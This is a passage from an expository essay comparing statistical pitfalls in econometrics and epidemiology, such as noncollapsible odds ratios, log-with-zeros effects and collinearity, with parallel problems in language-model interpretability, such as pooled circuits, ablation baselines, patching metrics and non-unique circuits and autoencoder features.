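### Estimators that keep the weights positive

Econometricians have developed estimators that avoid these problems. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's estimator compares places where treatment changed between two consecutive periods with places where it did not. In their three-period example, only periods 1 and 2 can be compared this way, and the estimator correctly gives an effect of 1. No untreated group remains by period 3, so the estimator can't measure the effect's growth to 4. They judged that about 80% of the two-way regressions in their survey had suitable comparison groups. In the two datasets they reanalysed, the new estimate differed significantly from the old one.

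Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe three remedies for regressions with several treatments. The first lets each treatment's effect vary with the control variables and then averages the effects over everyone, but it is imprecise when some kinds of people hardly ever receive one of the treatments. The second runs a separate regression for each treatment, using only its recipients and the control group. Its weights are never negative, but they differ between treatments, so the results are hard to compare. The third applies one set of positive weights to all treatments, which makes the results comparable but gives little weight to people who were very unlikely to receive one of the treatments.

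With these remedies, the analyst has some choice of which population to average over, which was not possible with the original coefficient. Each remedy gives a fair average for some population, though not always the one the analyst had in mind.

### Circuits found on pooled prompts

Researchers who look for circuits in neural networks also average over unlike cases. They collect prompts for a task, estimate how much each connection between components affects the answer to each prompt, and average the estimates across prompts. The connections with the largest averages form the circuit. This procedure gives one circuit per task, even if the network handles different prompts in different ways.

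Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They used GPT-2 Small and two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one experiment they deliberately mixed two tasks. One was addition, and the other was entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and must name the contents of one box. A faithfulness score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full network. A score of 0 means that it does no better than a network with every connection overwritten, and a negative score means that it does worse. The results for Llama were:

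| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two tasks rely on different connections, yet the mixed prompts produced one circuit that scored well on both. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. A researcher who didn't know about the mixture would have seen a faithful circuit and might have looked for a single method behind it.

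Rai and colleagues then asked whether a single task can contain a similar mixture. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each. Across the three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits transferred, and in seven neither did. The largest drop they highlight was on entity binding in Qwen, where a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

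The pairs that transferred in only one direction are hard to interpret. One variant may use everything the other does and more, or the two may use different methods that share some connections. The overlap between circuits, which is the number of shared connections divided by the number found in at least one of the two, doesn't show which explanation is right. Its median was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when one did and 0.45 when neither did. Some changes of wording didn't prevent transfer. In the task of continuing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred in both directions.

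Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found sharper divisions by identifying a separate circuit for each prompt. In one task, GPT-2 small had to choose a singular or plural verb. The sentence patterns, or templates, fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Templates also affected the circuits in Pythia-160M, another small model, and in two further tasks. Circuits can also vary with the settings of the analysis (discussed in a later section), but that wouldn't explain why they differ so clearly by template.

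Wu and colleagues also tested models trained to have mostly zero weights, which other researchers had built to make circuits smaller and easier to read. On two programming tasks, the average overlap between circuits from different templates was 0.21 to 0.45, and the averages for ordinary models of the same design fell within that range. As the number of nonzero weights fell, this overlap rose, but so did the overlap between circuits for different tasks, so the models may simply have been reusing their few connections for several purposes.

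Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal", because people can phrase the task in countless ways. Rai and colleagues instead propose grouping prompts by the connections that matter most for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. This method cleanly separated prompts from different tasks. Within tasks, it produced a clear division in four of the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, and a weaker one in another. Random groups showed a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, grouping was not consistently better than chance.

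The evidence doesn't fully support the pessimistic conclusion, because many of Rai and colleagues' circuits did transfer. But both studies used short, artificial prompts and models that were small or about two years old. Requests to a deployed assistant vary far more, so a circuit for a behavior such as refusing dangerous requests probably needs testing on many more phrasings than researchers usually try.

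### Labels taken from the strongest activations

Every prompt has some influence on a pooled circuit, but researchers who label a neuron or feature often read only the few passages that activate it most strongly and look for a common theme.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found that a neuron in BERT could appear to stand for one simple concept, judging by the sentences that activated it most in one collection of text, and for a different concept in another collection. Directions made up of many neurons had the same problem. The researchers attributed it partly to the shape of BERT's internal representations and partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one collection, and advised testing a proposed label on several datasets.

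Automated labelling spread the practice to far more components. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, based on passages that strongly activated them. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested these descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) and found high error rates even among the highest-scoring ones. They also found that the neurons had little or no causal influence on the concepts the descriptions named.

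Labels for sparse autoencoder features can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on 100 passages about making explosives and an activation of 2 on 9,900 passages about chemistry homework. Someone who reads only the top 20 passages will label the feature "explosives", although 95% of its total activation comes from homework. An alarm that goes off whenever the feature is active would be wrong 99% of the time, while one that goes off only above 5 would work well. The label is accurate only for strong activations, so an auditor needs to know whether a safety claim relies on strong or weak ones.

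*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) recommends showing the labelling model passages from across the range of activation strengths. The resulting labels cover more of what the feature responds to, but sometimes fit the strongest passages less well. One short label may not be able to cover the whole range and also fit the strongest passages closely.

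### Whether pooling can reverse a conclusion

The scores behind a pooled circuit are averages that give every prompt the same positive weight. If a connection helps on every prompt, its average score is positive, so the sign reversal that can occur with two-way fixed effects can't happen here. The average can still be wrong about some prompts. Suppose a connection adds 1 to the right answer's score on 90 prompts and subtracts 4 on the other 10. Its average is 0.5, but a developer who strengthened it would make those 10 answers worse. If it subtracted 9 instead, the average would be zero, and the connection would probably be left out of the circuit even though it affects every answer.

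Wu and colleagues report a circuit that seems to push an answer the wrong way. They took the circuit from a prompt beginning "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent", which calls for a singular verb, as in "the teachers the parent likes". In the full network, the probability of the right verb form was 0.12 higher than that of the wrong one. With the first prompt's circuit, the probability of the wrong form was 0.22 higher. The two prompts' own circuits had an overlap of only 0.13.

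This may be a failure to transfer rather than a reversal. Connections outside the circuit carried activations from a partner prompt, "The teachers the parents", which takes a plural verb. A circuit that did nothing would probably also have left the wrong form ahead, and Wu and colleagues don't report how far ahead it would have been. The −0.17 in Rai and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of a harmful circuit, because their score is zero when the circuit does nothing. However, that circuit came from a different task than the one it failed on, and the two tasks had not been pooled.

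Negative weights can still enter when researchers score a circuit. A common method divides the sum of the circuit's effects on all prompts by the sum of the full network's effects. The result is an average of the prompts' separate faithfulness scores, weighted in proportion to the network's effect on each prompt. If the network favours the wrong answer on a prompt, that weight is negative. Suppose the network's effects on three prompts are 4, 2 and −1, and the circuit's are 4, 2 and 1. A circuit that matched the network on every prompt would score 1, but this one scores 7/5, or 1.4, because it does the opposite of the network on the third prompt. Wu and colleagues found such prompts to be very rare, and researchers usually choose tasks that the model does well, so this probably distorts few published scores.

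Pooling therefore mostly obscures differences between prompts, and it reverses a conclusion only for prompts that differ from the majority. These prompts may matter most for safety, since someone trying to get around a safeguard will look for unusual phrasings. Researchers can find them by recording a connection's effect on each prompt before averaging, but only among the phrasings they thought to include.

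## Results that depend on scale and baseline

Even in a perfect experiment, the odds ratio for all patients together can be smaller than the odds ratio in every group of them. Suppose a trial enrols equal numbers of patients with mild and severe disease and assigns half of each group to a treatment at random:

| | Recover without treatment | Recover with treatment | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
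| Mild disease | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Severe disease | 0.1 | 0.5 | 9 |
| All patients | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.4 |

Treatment multiplies the odds of recovery by 9 in both mild cases (from 1 to 9) and severe ones (from 1/9 to 1). For all patients together, the odds rise from 0.43 to 2.33, a ratio of 5.4. Random assignment rules out confounding as the cause of this difference, and the arithmetic is correct.

### Odds ratios that shrink when averaged

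The recovery rate for all patients is the average of the two groups' rates, but the overall log odds are not the average of the groups' log odds. With treatment, the groups' log odds are 2.2 and 0, which average 1.1, but the overall recovery rate of 0.7 has log odds of 0.85. Without treatment, the average is −1.1 and the overall value is −0.85. Both overall values are closer to zero than the averages, so the difference in log odds between treatment and no treatment is 1.7 rather than 2.2.

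Statisticians call this property noncollapsibility. *Making apples from oranges* describes a more extreme case, in which treatment multiplies everyone's odds by 10 but people's starting log odds are spread evenly between −10 and 10. The odds ratio for the whole population is about 1.6, because most people are almost certain to have the outcome, or almost certain not to, with or without treatment.

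This makes logistic coefficients hard to compare across models. One team might adjust for severity and report a coefficient of 2.2, while another leaves severity out and reports 1.7. Both are right, because the first coefficient describes patients of known severity and the second describes the population as a whole. But a reader might think that severity had confounded the second study. Researchers often measure confounding by how much a coefficient changes when they add the suspected confounders. *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* explains why this misleads in logistic models. The coefficient can change without any confounding, or stay the same despite confounding if noncollapsibility cancels it out.

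Risk ratios don't have this problem. In the trial they are 1.8 for mild cases, 5 for severe ones and 2.3 overall, which is between the two. Pearce (2026) writes in *Collapsibility in case-control studies* that the rate ratio is noncollapsible, but usually less so than the odds ratio. Case-control studies compare people who fell ill with a sample of others, and they report odds ratios. If the researchers sampled from those who were still well at the end, the result estimates a true odds ratio and is noncollapsible. If they sampled from everyone present at the start, the same calculation estimates a risk ratio, so readers can't tell from the published number alone which ratio it estimates.

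The scale can also decide which group seems to benefit more. Both groups in the trial gain 40 percentage points. In relative terms, the chance of recovery rises more in severe cases (to 5 times its original value, against 1.8 times in mild cases), but the chance of staying ill falls more in mild cases (to one fifth of its original value, against five ninths in severe cases).

### Percentage changes from zero

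Economists often analyse the logarithm of an outcome, because a small change in the logarithm is roughly a percentage change in the outcome. But zero has no logarithm, and outcomes such as hours worked are often zero. A common solution is to use log(1 + Y), where Y is the outcome, or a similar function called the inverse hyperbolic sine. Both are zero when Y is zero and grow like the logarithm when Y is large.

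Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, prove that if a treatment changes the share of people at zero, changing the units can give the average effect any magnitude on a scale such as log(1 + Y). Suppose one person goes from 10 to 20 hours of work a week and another from 0 to 10. On this scale, the first person's effect is 0.65 in hours and 0.69 in minutes, while the second person's is 2.4 in hours and 6.4 in minutes. The second effect depends more on the units because a rise from zero has no percentage change.

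Chen and Roth repeated the analyses in ten articles from the *American Economic Review* after multiplying the outcome by 100, as if converting dollars to cents. Five of the ten estimates changed by more than 100%. One of these came from a South African trial in which Carranza and colleagues gave job seekers certified test results to show to employers. The trial's estimated effect on weekly hours was 0.201, which Carranza and colleagues described as a 20% increase. Chen and Roth got 0.417 when they measured work in hours per year and 0.031 when they measured it in full-time jobs (40 hours a week).

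They also show that multiplying the outcome by a large factor changes the estimate by about the effect on the share of people with an outcome above zero, times the logarithm of the factor. In the South African trial, certification raised the share of people with any work by 5.5 percentage points. The logarithm of 52 is 3.95, and 0.055 × 3.95 is 0.217, almost exactly the difference between the weekly and yearly estimates.

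A better transformation can't solve the problem. Chen and Roth prove that no measure defined at zero can be an average of individual effects, be independent of units, and be calculable from the outcomes of the treated and untreated groups alone. An economist has to give up one of these properties, and they suggest choosing according to the purpose of the study:

- For a percentage, compare the group averages. Treated job seekers worked 9.84 hours a week and the others 8.85, so the increase was 11%, or 15% after adjustment for other variables.
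- To give more weight to people who start with little, state openly how much a move from zero is worth. In a study of bribes at the Mozambican border, Sequeira's original estimate of −3.7 was close to what Chen and Roth obtained when they valued a move from zero to the smallest bribe at 300 log points, a very large weight.
- To separate finding work from working longer, estimate the two effects separately. For people who would have worked anyway, the effect on log hours could be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.28, so the trial can't show whether their hours rose or fell.

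### Measuring a patch by probability, score or divergence

A language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With only two candidate words, this is the formula of logistic regression, so the same problem arises as with odds ratios. If the two groups of patients were two prompts, and a component added 2.2 to the right word's lead on each, a researcher who averaged the probabilities before converting back to logits would find that it added only 1.7. Researchers can avoid this by averaging the differences in logits instead. Epidemiologists can't do the equivalent, because they can observe whether a patient recovered but not the patient's probability of recovering.

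Researchers commonly measure the effect of a patch in three ways. The first is the change in the right word's probability. The second is the change in the logit difference, which is the right word's score minus a wrong word's. The third is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole set of probabilities is from the set in the run that supplied the activations, and is zero when the two are identical.

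These measures can rank components differently. Suppose a model knows only three words, and a researcher patches activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt. The model's scores for Paris, Rome and London are 3, 0 and 2 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and 0, 3 and 2 on the Colosseum prompt. Patching component A raises the score of Paris by 2, and patching component B lowers the score of Rome by 3:

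| | Probability of Paris | Paris score minus Rome score | Divergence from Eiffel Tower run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 3.5% | −3 | 2.01 |
| A patched | 21.2% | −1 | 0.80 |
| B patched | 10.7% | 0 | 1.01 |

A matters more when measured by probability or divergence, but B matters more when measured by logit difference. B removes Rome's lead over Paris, but it mostly raises the probability of London, to 79%. A is the better choice for a researcher asking what makes the model say "Paris", and B is better for one asking what decides between Paris and Rome.

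Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found such disagreements in real models. They restored groups of neuron layers in GPT-2 XL at different positions in factual prompts to see where the model retrieves a fact. When they disrupted the prompts by swapping in another name, the effect at the end of the subject's name was 4.33 times the effect in the middle by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so which position had the larger effect depended on the measure.

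Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", although two attention heads make that answer less likely. In Zhang and Nanda's altered prompts, the right name had an average probability of 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than three percentage points on average. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 2.2 points, too little to pass their test for an important head. The logit difference has no such limit, and it identified both heads.

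The choice of scale matters most for very rare or very reliable behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a word's score can raise its probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on where it started. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires adding 9.22 to the score, though the probability rises by less than one percentage point. If that is the probability of refusing a dangerous request, the model goes from failing once in a hundred requests to once in a million.

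The measures often agree. *Weight Patching* (2026) found nearly the same important heads and neurons with the divergence as with a measure based on the network's internal activations. Agreement is reassuring, but a researcher has to calculate both measures to know whether they agree.

### What to put in a component's place

A drug trial has an untreated group for comparison, but a network has no natural state in which a component is absent, so a researcher who ablates one has to choose a value to put in its place. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 8 to 12 across a set of prompts, with an average of 10. On a prompt where it is 12, setting it to zero lowers it by 12, setting it to the average lowers it by 2, and using its value from another prompt (resampling) lowers it by 0 to 4. Setting it to zero removes everything the neuron contributes, while the other two methods remove only what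 distinguishes one prompt from another.

The replacement can therefore determine which components belong in a circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) illustrates this with a tiny transformer built to report what share of the letters so far are x's. One of its connections matters only because it carries the letters' positions, which are the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if it is set to zero, which destroys the position information, but not if it is resampled, which changes nothing. Three automated search methods recovered the resampling circuit perfectly, though earlier researchers had marked them down for failing to find the zero-ablation circuit.

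Miller and colleagues also retested the circuit behind the "John and Mary" completions. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name when they replaced the components outside it with averages. Resampling instead of averaging gave lower scores. Cutting individual connections instead of whole components raised the typical score to well over 100% when the test distinguished between positions in the sentence. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed had each used a different procedure. Such scores can also be unstable because they are ratios. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another.

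More recent results help to show when the replacement matters. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tested small circuits for individual predictions in a model with the design of GPT-2 small:

| | Zero | Average | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit removed, prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Only the circuit kept, prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The choice of replacement value hardly matters when Oskin removes the circuit, but it matters a great deal when he keeps the circuit and replaces everything else. The circuit then scores high if the other components are set to zero. Oskin attributes this to the many components that make the predicted word less likely. Setting them to zero removes their effect, so the circuit looks better than it is. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar result in a Llama model, where a comparison set of heads scored well when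 everything else was set to zero, although removing those heads did much less damage than removing the circuit.

Other studies fit this pattern. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed circuits from five models, and the accuracy lost under zero ablation had a correlation of 0.97 with the accuracy lost under average ablation. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), replacing the same few heads in three different ways had the same effect. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), by contrast, kept only the circuits and replaced the rest, first with values from altered prompts. When it used averages instead, two of the circuits scored zero while another still scored 0.92. The choice of replacement values seemed to matter more when more connections were replaced.

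Claiming that a component is necessary is therefore usually safer than claiming that a circuit is sufficient, but the choice of replacement can still affect the results when researchers remove one head at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify the backup heads behind self-repair in GPT-2 small. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, removing single heads scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement. A method that accounts for other removed heads scored at least 0.94 with all four replacements.

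The baseline also includes the state of the other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine two components, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. Disrupting one of them in a normal run changes nothing, because the other still works, but restoring either one in a disrupted run brings the answer back. If the network needs both components, disrupting either one loses the answer, and restoring only one in a disrupted run does not bring it back. In either case, a researcher who runs only one of these two tests could miss both components.

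### Choosing the question before the number

Chen and Roth's advice to settle the purpose first also applies to networks. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the "John and Mary" circuit should include whatever leads the model to predict that a name comes next, and average ablation if the circuit only has to choose between names. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a standard replacement, the constant that harms the network's performance least. This shows how well the network could perform without the information the component carries, but a developer who plans to set the component to zero needs to know the effect of that specific change.

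Reporting several scales is good practice in both fields. A trial report can give the risk in each group so that readers can calculate any ratio they need. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures of a patch, since each takes little extra computation once the model has run. When the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most. They also recommend checking the scores of the correct and wrong answers separately, because a patch that damages the model as a whole may lower the wrong answer's score and look like an improvement.

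Stating the baseline makes results comparable, but it doesn't mean the baseline was a good choice. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fixes the altered version of each prompt because that version largely defines the task. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports how the effects of the same heads vary when they are removed and when they are patched in each direction. Choosing the baseline that gives the lowest scores isn't a reliable rule. Miller and colleagues found that resampling was stricter than using averages, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that good scores were easier to get with patching, and used averages because the resulting circuits were more complete.

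## Different explanations that fit equally well

Researchers can settle the question, the scale and the baseline and still find that several answers fit their results equally well. Suppose a hospital always prescribes two drugs together in equal doses, and patients' scores on a recovery test rise by 2 points for each unit of the pair. An analyst fits this equation:

expected improvement = β₁ × dose of drug 1 + β₂ × dose of drug 2

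Any two coefficients that add up to 2 fit the records equally well:

| β₁ and β₂ | One unit of each drug | One unit of drug 1 alone | One unit of drug 2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 5 and −3 | +2 | +5 | −3 |

The three equations make identical predictions for every patient in the records, but different predictions for a patient prescribed only one of the drugs. According to the one with coefficients of 5 and −3, drug 2 does harm, and stopping it would more than double the benefit.

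Inputs that move together like this are collinear. Data on a million more patients on equal doses wouldn't help the analyst choose between the explanations, but data on a few patients on unequal doses would. When inputs are exactly collinear, software often drops one of them, so an auditor might see a coefficient of 2 for drug 1 and no mention of drug 2.

### Identification

A quantity is identified if the available evidence and stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives the usual statistical definition, roughly that a parameter is identifiable if different values of it imply different distributions of data. The drug coefficients are not identifiable because all three pairs imply the same data.

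Dufour and Hsiao (2008) add in *Identification* that a quantity calculated from the parameters can be identifiable even when the parameters are not, as long as it takes the same value in every version of the model that fits. The two drug coefficients add up to 2 in every row of the table, so the hospital knows the drugs' combined effect but not the effect of either alone.

Assumptions can narrow the possibilities. If doctors know that neither drug does harm, both coefficients must lie between 0 and 2, which rules out 5 and −3. Econometricians call this set identification. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2019) lists it among more than two dozen terms for kinds of identification in the econometrics literature. The equation doesn't show whether its coefficients came from the data or from an assumption.

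### Age, date and generation in studies of obesity

The hospital could prescribe one drug alone, but some collinear inputs can never be separated. Health researchers often want to know whether a trend comes from people's age, from changes that affect everyone at a certain date (period effects), or from differences between generations (cohort effects). They might fit this equation:

expected rate = a × age + p × year + c × year of birth

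Year of birth equals the year minus age. Adding any number k to the coefficients for age and year of birth, and subtracting it from the coefficient for year, therefore leaves the predictions unchanged, because k × age − k × year + k × (year − age) is zero. Suppose obesity rises by 0.3 percentage points a year at every age, and at any given date it is equally common at all ages. With coefficients of 0 for age, 0.3 for year and 0 for year of birth, the whole trend is an effect of the date. Coefficients of 0.3, 0 and 0.3 fit equally well, but they mean that the date has no effect and that obesity becomes more common as people age and with each later year of birth.

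*A New Approach to Age-Period-Cohort Analysis Using Partial Least Squares Regression* gives the example of rising type 1 diabetes in children. Doctors may have become better at diagnosing it, which would be a period effect, or better hygiene may have reduced early infections, which would be a cohort effect.

*Flexible age-period-cohort modelling illustrated using obesity prevalence data* describes the evidence on period and cohort effects in obesity as conflicting. It says the distinction matters for prevention because new laws and taxes tend to affect all ages at once, while other influences reach one generation first. *Prevalence patterns of overweight and obesity in the world* and a study of Australian women found a cohort effect, but studies in the United States and Denmark found a period effect and no cohort effect. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the populations.

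These studies agree more about how obesity curves with age. The worldwide, American and Danish studies all found that obesity becomes more common with age and then less common. Adding k changes the slope of such a curve but not how sharply it bends, so the data identify the bend.

Researchers must make an assumption to get separate coefficients. *An age‐period‐cohort approach to studying long‐term trends in obesity and overweight*, a study of England, grouped survey dates into two-year periods and birth years into five-year cohorts, but kept single years of age. Age and birth year then no longer add up exactly to the survey date, so the software can calculate separate coefficients. This assumes that people within a group are alike, so the researchers repeated the analysis with other groupings to check whether the results changed.

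### Models with almost the same accuracy

Different models can fit almost equally well even when their inputs are not perfectly collinear. Suppose a lender has credit scores from two agencies, measured in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation of 0.95. An index of repayment equals the sum of the two scores plus random noise with a variance of 4. A model with both scores explains 49.4% of the variance in the index. A model with either score alone, and a coefficient of 1.95, explains 48.1%.

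The lender has little reason to prefer one agency, but an applicant might. If one agency's records contain a mistake that puts someone two standard deviations below average, while the other agency rates the same person as average, the model using only the first score predicts −3.9, the model using only the second predicts 0, and the model using both predicts −2. Whether the person gets a loan may depend on which model the lender chooses, even though that choice hardly affects the lender's accuracy.

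Statisticians call a collection of models with nearly the same accuracy a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film about conflicting accounts of one crime. For example, in Rudin's comparison of court risk scores, described earlier, COMPAS and the three-rule model were about equally accurate, although the three-rule model uses far fewer factors. The factors in each model describe how that model makes its predictions, but they don't show what makes people more likely to be arrested.

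An auditor can still learn from a collection of models that fit equally well. If a variable has a large role in every accurate model, accurate predictions from these data probably require it. If some accurate models don't use the variable, its coefficient in any one model depends partly on which model the analyst chose.

### Every explanation of a very small network

Researchers usually publish one circuit for a behaviour and one account of what it does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's criteria lead to a single explanation. They used networks small enough for a computer to try every candidate explanation. One network, with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, learned the exclusive-or function, which gives 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

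They first tested every possible circuit in this network by removing all the neurons and connections outside it. They found 85 circuits that still got every answer right. For each of these, they then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that matched its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such readings on average, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for a place in the network that carries it out. One algorithm for exclusive-or has two intermediate steps:

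u = A or B

v = A and B

output = u and not v

To check whether a neuron holds u, a researcher patches in its activation from one input (the source) while the network runs on another (the base). If the source is (1, 1) and the base is (0, 0), then under the algorithm u changes to 1 while v stays at 0, so the output should be 1. This is a demanding prediction because exclusive-or gives 0 for both original inputs.

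The four possible inputs give 16 pairs of source and base. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A perfect match requires a score of 1 for every intermediate step.

Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the network with 85 circuits, and both matched perfectly. There were 159 perfect matches, counting the different groups of neurons and ranges of activation that could represent the algorithms' steps. In a second network trained on the same task, they tried all 56 formulas for exclusive-or up to a certain depth. The test rejected 52 of them, but the other four all matched.

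Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit in the second network. In 12 of them, a particular neuron computes "not both inputs are on", and in the other 12 it computes "neither input is on". The cut-offs they report imply that the neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are off, lower when one is on and lowest when both are on. The reading depends on where a researcher divides these levels into 0 and 1. A description with three levels would cover both readings, so some of the conflict comes from requiring every neuron to be either 0 or 1.

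As Méloux and colleagues widened the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Spare capacity may therefore cause part of the problem, and a language model, which performs thousands of tasks, may have less of it. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

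### Alternative circuits in language models

Goodfire described a riddle about *The Lion King* that a model answers with "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked whether such a group of neurons is the only one that could produce the change. Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can list every subset of a small group of neurons, and Yavuz did this.

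He tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on two-step questions, such as naming a character related to the hero of The Lion King. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question that asked only for the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

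Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the preferred answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had lower confidence in the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where it had higher confidence. He chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the role of confidence needs another test. Activations from unrelated questions also removed much of the right answer's lead, so part of the effect was general disruption.

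Yavuz's simpler experiment, on capital cities, shows how the usual evidence can fit two explanations. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, and had a similar effect on new questions. Doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons could store facts about capitals, or they could supply a constant signal that the network needs. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. This suggests the second explanation, and Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carry information about any particular city.

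Circuits with different connections can also work in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence made up of common words, rare words or a mixture. The circuits' connections differed, but circuits found on one kind of word generally worked on the others. Connections that appeared for most kinds of word recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

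Repeated searches on the same kind of input also produced different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many equivalent circuits each time. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the methods distinguished the rules. They suggest running the search several times and keeping the connections that recur.

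This is fairly good news for an auditor, because the disagreement mostly concerns parts of the circuit that the network can do without. That pattern may not hold generally, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its own alternative circuits were not interchangeable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead tries to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when researchers slightly change the examples they use to find it.

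The way researchers test a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### Autoencoders that find different features

Sparse autoencoders produce a list of features, often called a dictionary. Some researchers hoped this list would contain a network's true building blocks, in which case two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights.

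Paulo and Belrose compared two dictionaries by pairing their features so that the average similarity between partners was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner by both its encoder and decoder weights, and if the partners' directions were within about 45 degrees of each other in both cases. With 131,000 features trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. With about 33,000 features trained on a much smaller model, 42% were. Across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run.

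Many of the features found in only one run made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other run's dictionary had nothing similar. Someone who used only that dictionary could not have known the feature was missing.

The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for GPT-2. Of the larger dictionary's features, 657 (43%) had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so they carried information it had missed. An earlier post by Bussmann and Leask, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, puts the share of new features at about 35%, although it reports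 the same 657 features for this pair.

A larger dictionary can divide up the same information differently from a smaller one, rather than only adding features to it. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, and would need two to describe a blue square. A dictionary with room for nine could have one feature for each combination and would need only one. Training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time, so it favours the nine combinations, even though the six simpler features contain the same information. Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. When they trained another autoencoder on the features themselves, it split a feature for Einstein into parts such as scientists, famous people and Germany.

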